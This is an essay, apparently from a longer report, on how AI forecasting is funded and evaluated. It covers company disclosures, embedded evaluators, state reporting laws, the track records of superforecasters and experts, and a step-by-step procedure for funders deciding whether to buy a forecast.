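The simplest alternative is for companies to publish what they know. OpenAI did this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports its pretraining loss over time, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

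Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing released products. It is useful evidence for the 100-hour question because it makes a sudden slowdown in the trend look less likely, although nobody has a reliable formula for converting pretraining loss into a time horizon. Outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code.

Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

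Anyone who forecasts AI progress from computing power needs to know how much of it companies use. Suppose a new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods and 24 times last year's computing power. If outsiders think the company used four times as much computing power as last year, they will attribute the remaining factor of six to better methods. If it used only twice as much, better methods account for a factor of twelve, and a forecaster who expects a chip shortage to slow AI progress should be less confident that it will.

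A company that publishes such information benefits by influencing what governments and investors expect, and by looking open without revealing its methods. The California law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's figures would put most of the 2026 Claude models below that threshold, including some that Kaplan said had advanced the frontier.

Voluntary publication is unreliable because the company chooses what to publish and can stop at any time. If OpenAI didn't update its record next year, outsiders wouldn't know whether progress had slowed or the company had found something it wanted to keep from competitors. A sponsor could ask companies to commit to publishing the same measure every quarter, even when the result is embarrassing.

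### Evaluators with access to the company

A company that wants outsiders to believe its results can let someone else check them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

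The companies get a more believable report than they could write themselves, while keeping most details from competitors. That could help them with customers and regulators. Forecasters get conclusions about unreleased models and internal research. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was useful to the AI Futures Project even after Anthropic cut parts of it.

Redactions would do less damage if evaluators published forecasts as well as evidence. An evaluator who has seen several companies' unreleased models could publish an 80% probability for the 100-hour question without revealing any test result. METR is a poor choice for this question because it publishes the estimate that settles it and decides which models to measure first. Apollo Research or another evaluator would not have this conflict of interest.

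The evaluators depend on the companies for access, and they may soften a report to keep it. They also have inside information, so they need the same ban on trading as employees.

### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

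These laws cover some of the information that markets reward least. An employee who has seen alarming test results can report them under legal protection, while a bet based on them would have an expected profit of $39. If states published incident counts, forecasters could use them to settle questions about risk.

But companies report incidents only after they happen, and none of these requirements makes a company reveal how capable its next model will be. A company that must report what it finds may also have a reason to look less carefully. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which should make it harder for them to do this.

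A legal duty to report benefits a company because its competitors have to report too. A company that discloses an incident voluntarily may look more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet, and a legal duty reduces this disadvantage. It also gives the company's lawyers a fixed list of what to disclose, which is easier to plan for than public pressure to disclose everything.

### Asking the staff

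AI companies could also ask their employees for forecasts and publish a summary. There is some evidence that employees forecast well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts. Google's traders were too optimistic about their company at first, but this faded as they gained experience.

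An internal market warns managers when a project is running late, which employees may not want to do in person. Some managers won't welcome the warning, since a price of 20 cents on the official launch date is embarrassing. A survey that pays a fixed fee avoids a visible price and gives employees nothing to gain from delaying a launch.

The company still has to worry about what the published number tells its competitors. An independent organisation could reduce this problem by surveying several companies' staff anonymously and publishing one combined forecast. Suppose employees at three companies give their own employer a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of releasing a 100-hour model by June. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

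1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 66%

The examination board learns that it should redesign its projects, and the public can't tell which company is ahead. Each company can work out a little more from its own forecast. The one that forecast 40% can calculate that its two rivals' forecasts add up to 44%, but not what each one forecast. With only two companies in the survey, each could work out the other's forecast exactly, so the organiser would need at least three.

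Each company would get an estimate of its rivals' progress in return for sharing approximate information about its own. That is a reasonable trade for a company in the middle of the field, but the leader would give away more than it learned and might refuse to join. The organiser could offer to publish only a range, or to wait a month before publishing. It should also keep individual answers from employers, so that staff can give a low forecast without worrying about their jobs.

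## Judging what the money bought

For years, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) paid for much of the work on forecasting AI. It made forecasting one of its focus areas and gave more than $50 million in over 30 grants.

### Where the grants went

The largest award, described in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), gave the institute $10.08 million over three years to study forecasting methods, estimate existential risks and look for early warning signs of them. The institute had received about $6.3 million for similar research in 2022. Metaculus received $5.5 million that year to develop its platform. These three awards make up roughly two fifths of the total.

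Smaller grants paid for particular projects. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about AI, and $60,000 to analyse accuracy in past forecasting competitions. It also awarded a $75,000 prize for the institute's report on its 2022 tournament.

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It gave no reason on the fund's web page or in its notice to applicants a month earlier. The foundation still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI programme, Navigating Transformative AI.

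The main grantees continued their work, with the Forecasting Research Institute running its monthly expert panel and its tests of AI forecasters, and Metaculus running its contests for bots. The institute's chief executive said that most of its money already went to AI projects or to automating forecasting research, and that it would automate much more of that research.

Relying on one funder affects which questions forecasters answer. The Forecasting Fund supported tournaments on subjects related to Coefficient Giving's other interests, such as catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Questions on subjects such as school examinations or bookkeepers' pensions were scarce without anyone having to forbid them. Now that the AI programme pays for some of the work, forecasting projects may have to compete with AI safety research for funding, and good questions on other subjects may have no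 obvious sponsor.

A forecaster who depends on one foundation also has a reason to avoid results that make the foundation's priorities look mistaken. The institute shows little sign of doing this. It published the superforecasters' very low estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though its main funder, Coefficient Giving, spends heavily on preventing that. But Coefficient Giving also commissions forecasts from the institute to guide its grants, and is one of the few outsiders that can see the institute's confidential work.

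### How forecasts of AI turned out

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best comparison of experts and superforecasters on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

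| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. If the questions were unrelated, a reader who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four outcomes partly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than most people expected. If they count as one piece of evidence, the odds are about three to one.

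Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued about AI for years, also forecast the Olympiad result in 2022. They did about as well as the tournament's experts or better, and Yudkowsky gave that result roughly seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that a sponsor should look for people who have studied AI closely, whether or not they have won general forecasting tournaments.

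The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster didn't beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts helped a lot, but even the medians didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events, which suited these rules.

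A sponsor should therefore compare any forecast it buys with one it could get for free. For the 100-hour question, extending METR's trend takes two lines of arithmetic and gives a date in mid-June 2027. If a panel charges $10,800 and reaches the same answer, the sponsor has bought reassurance and perhaps some reasons for the date, but not a better forecast.

A different group did better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic about AI's abilities than most experts.

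| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
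| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were very good for RE-Bench and FrontierMath and reasonable for most of the others, but revenue was almost twice what the group expected. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

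Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of four dangers. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI systems acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that danger.

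These results suggest that forecasters are better at predicting AI's test scores than its real-world effects. That is a problem for planners, who usually care about jobs or harm. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these effects to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round with questions on test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, so we will soon have a second year of results to compare.

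The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has had fewer questions resolve. In the clearest early result, a model reached the median expert's 2030 forecast on a programming test shortly after the survey closed. The panel has since raised its forecasts of AI's importance in 2040. The institute reports that, on a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. These forecasts can't be checked until 2040.

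The evidence comes from only 14 questions, the tournament's four on AI and the survey's ten that have been resolved, and most of the answers depend on the same few companies' progress. Detecting a modest difference in skill takes about 350 questions. Metaculus's larger record suggests that AI is hard to forecast. By early 2024, its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.182 on AI questions and 0.11 overall. But questions about AI may also have less obvious answers than, say, whether a safe incumbent will win an election.

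Accuracy on these short questions also hasn't shown whom to trust about the distant future. In the tournament, it was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

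### Dates that keep moving

The AI Futures Project has a more detailed record than most forecasters because it grades itself and publishes every revision. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives predictive accuracy as its goal. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project later raised that estimate to about 75%.

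The forecasts then moved earlier three times in 2026:

- In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers (the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)).
- In August, the dates moved slightly earlier, and Lifland and colleagues wrote that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident".
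- In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which was very unlikely under their August model. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Applying the same 80% to that range gives an AI speed-up of between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. If the true figure is 1.2 rather than 1.7, the August model may have been only slightly wrong.

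None of the project's main date forecasts has resolved, so the revisions show that it responds to evidence but don't show that it is accurate. The new dates also depend heavily on the method. The methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November gave central estimates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

How much the difference between the August and November forecasts matters depends on the decision. An official planning a retraining course that would finish in late 2029 should expect very capable AI before then under either forecast. But a company deciding whether to hire programmers on two-year contracts might well choose differently depending on which forecast it used.

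### Whether forecasting deserves the money

In April 2026, a former top-ranked trader on Manifold argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. The trader had also made a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, and so had a personal interest in people admiring good forecasters.

The trader mainly complained that forecasting is a tool in search of a problem, as blockchain was. Philanthropists had spent nearly $100 million on it, by the trader's count, and volunteers had spent thousands of working years. Other causes had produced clear results, such as getting hens out of cages or, in the case of a malaria charity, saving about 200,000 lives. The trader knew of no similar case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few large successes also have to stop funding the ones that fail.

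The trader also argued that if forecasts were useful, people would spend more on teams that answer important questions and less on platforms and software. The trader added that forecasting is an enjoyable game that lets people feel they are improving the world when they move a price from 57% to 53%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who declared an obvious interest, replied that much of the benefit was confidential. The institute had informed AI companies' policies on when to develop more capable models, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. Its work also appeared in the *International AI Safety Report* and in major newspapers.

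The institute gave one example that outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. The institute says their forecast helped persuade Coefficient Giving to request proposals for better tests, and the published request cites the tournament.

This is an example of a forecast informing a decision without having to be very accurate. The tournament's participants underestimated how quickly scores would rise, but faster progress strengthened the case for harder tests. However, the organisation that changed its mind was also the institute's main funder, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have paid for new tests anyway.

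The citations are weaker evidence, because a citation in a government report shows that its writers found a forecast relevant, but not that a minister did anything differently. One commenter added that a forecast might change a decision for the worse, and that the institute had assumed its influence was good.

The trader's evidence has gaps too. Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants account for about half of the nearly $100 million the trader cited, and the trader didn't list the rest. Malaria charities can compare villages with and without nets, but nobody can see what an AI company would have decided about safety without the forecast. Most policy research would lose its funding if it had to provide that kind of comparison. The institute's chief executive preferred comparisons with think tanks and data publishers such as Our World in Data, but found most evaluations of such organisations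 disappointing as well.

Confidentiality leaves the dispute partly unresolved. It is a believable reason for silence, since national security officials rarely explain their decisions, but it would also protect an organisation that had little impact to report. The trader offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and review the cases. The institute said it had shared details with its funders so that they could judge its impact. Coefficient Giving had closed the Forecasting Fund shortly before the dispute began but kept making some forecasting grants, which is consistent with either side's account.

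A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform suggested pooling private examples and estimating what they were worth. Organisations interested in using forecasts spend more than $100 billion a year between them, the researcher said, though most would probably do nothing substantial with the forecasts. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of that spending:

- If they make it 0.1% more effective, the gain is $1 million a year.
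- If they make it 1% more effective, the gain is $10 million a year.

Repaying $50 million of grants would take fifty years at $1 million a year and five years at $10 million a year. Nobody has measured either percentage, so this kind of estimate can support almost any conclusion. An experiment would be more useful, and the researcher was already working on one.

Both sides of the dispute agree on some of the weaknesses. The chief executive was "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts' and superforecasters' predictions of AI test results, and wanted to identify people who do better. The chief executive also said the panel had too few people who expected AI to transform society to test that view fairly against predictions of more gradual change.

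The chief executive expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which is plausible. By July, 17 AI systems ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary list covering one type of question in ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If forecasts become that cheap, funders will have more reason to pay for tests of which forecasts to trust than to pay people to make more of them. The chief executive thinks officials most often need conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce cyberattacks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting first among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to prove.

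### Probabilities without reasons

Another complaint is that forecasts are often published as numbers without explanations. An official who reads that the 100-hour question stands at 55% can't tell whether the forecasters expect a slowdown in research, a late release or a delay at METR, each of which calls for different preparations.

Tournaments encourage forecasters to spend little time on each question. Organisers need many questions to tell skill from luck, so entrants often face 30 to 50 and gain more from a quick look at each than from ten hours on one. Even in an institute project on whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each.

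Asking for explanations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the institute's panel produces far more of them than any official will read. A planner would get more from a short model with adjustable numbers, such as the date of each company's next release and the chance that it passes 100 hours. The institute's chief executive agrees that forecasts work best alongside detailed research, but said this research doesn't exist yet for many topics.

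Market prices come with even less explanation. Asterisk (2026) sorted about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found 6,797, or 3.5%, that might be useful to someone other than a gambler. The writer used to work at Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in finding fault with markets. But he also gives a clear example of a forecast changing a decision. He says he cancelled a trip in February 2020 because Metaculus had alerted him to COVID-19.

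He found the best evidence of demand in markets on wars and other risks. Journalists quote these prices, and energy traders and shipping companies probably use them, although he did not measure what anyone did as a result. He thought the AI markets were too poor to help firms choose suppliers or governments choose regulations.

Even markets on important subjects can go unused. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as academics had recommended. They attracted about $8,000 each. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000, and they did. Asterisk found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the prices. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for a decade with little effect on institutions, so accuracy alone isn't enough to get institutions to use forecasts.

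Coefficient Giving explained this in its call for proposals. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently, even though the election matters. The forecast is useful only to someone whose plans would be different at 60% than at 45%.

### A procedure for the next grant

A funder can find that person before paying for a forecast. Suppose it is considering the $50,000 research project on the 100-hour question for the 100 examination boards.

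It should begin by naming the decision, the person who will make it and the deadline. Here, each board's head of assessment must decide by the end of January 2027 whether to redesign the take-home project. Naming these may show that the question needs changing. The boards care whether students can use a capable model, even if METR hasn't measured it, so the forecasters should also estimate the chance that a capable model is released too late for METR to measure it by the deadline.

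Next, the funder should ask each board for the probability at which it would change its plan. For a board choosing between a $40,000 redesign and the risk of a $100,000 failure, this is 40%. Some boards may say they would redesign the project whatever the forecast, perhaps because a scandal would end someone's career, and the research is worth nothing to them. It is worth $5,000 to each board that would act on it, so the funder needs at least ten such boards to justify spending $50,000.

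Each board should then write down its current probability and what it would do without any new research. Otherwise, people will later remember having believed the forecast all along. The funder should also record the forecast from METR's trend and an $8 forecast from an AI system. If the boards change their plans because of these forecasts, the expensive research can add less.

The funder should buy the forecast only after that. It should ask for a probability, a short explanation and the evidence that would move the forecast across 40%. If it uses AI systems, it should choose them by their track records instead of averaging them all. The ten best bots nearly matched Metaculus's professionals in summer 2026, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points per question.

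Suppose the research gives 30%, and 60 boards that had planned to redesign their projects decide not to. If 30% is right, they save an average of $10,000 each, or $600,000 in total. But if the true probability is 50%, they lose the same amount. A forecast that changes decisions can therefore do as much harm as good, so the funder has to check its accuracy as well as its influence.

Influence is easier to check, because the funder can compare each board's decision with the plan the board wrote down earlier. The funder could also publish the forecast, give a random half of the boards a personal briefing, and see whether the briefed boards respond differently. This would show whether the problem is the forecast or the way boards hear about it.

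Judging accuracy takes longer. If a public model reaches 100 hours in June, the 60 boards will have to re-examine their students and will probably blame the forecasters, but events correctly forecast at 30% should still happen three times in ten. The funder should score the forecast alongside the boards' original 50%, the trend and the $8 forecast, and keep the same records for every forecast it buys.

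These records would also help answer the trader's question to the institute's chief executive about when funders should give up. The research on the 100-hour question was supposed to have an even chance of changing the boards' plans. If a funder buys 20 unrelated forecasts and is told that each has the same even chance of changing a decision, about ten should do so. If that estimate is right, there is a less than 1% chance that fewer than five will. A funder who sees so few should conclude that the research is less informative than promised or that its intended users were never going to use it.
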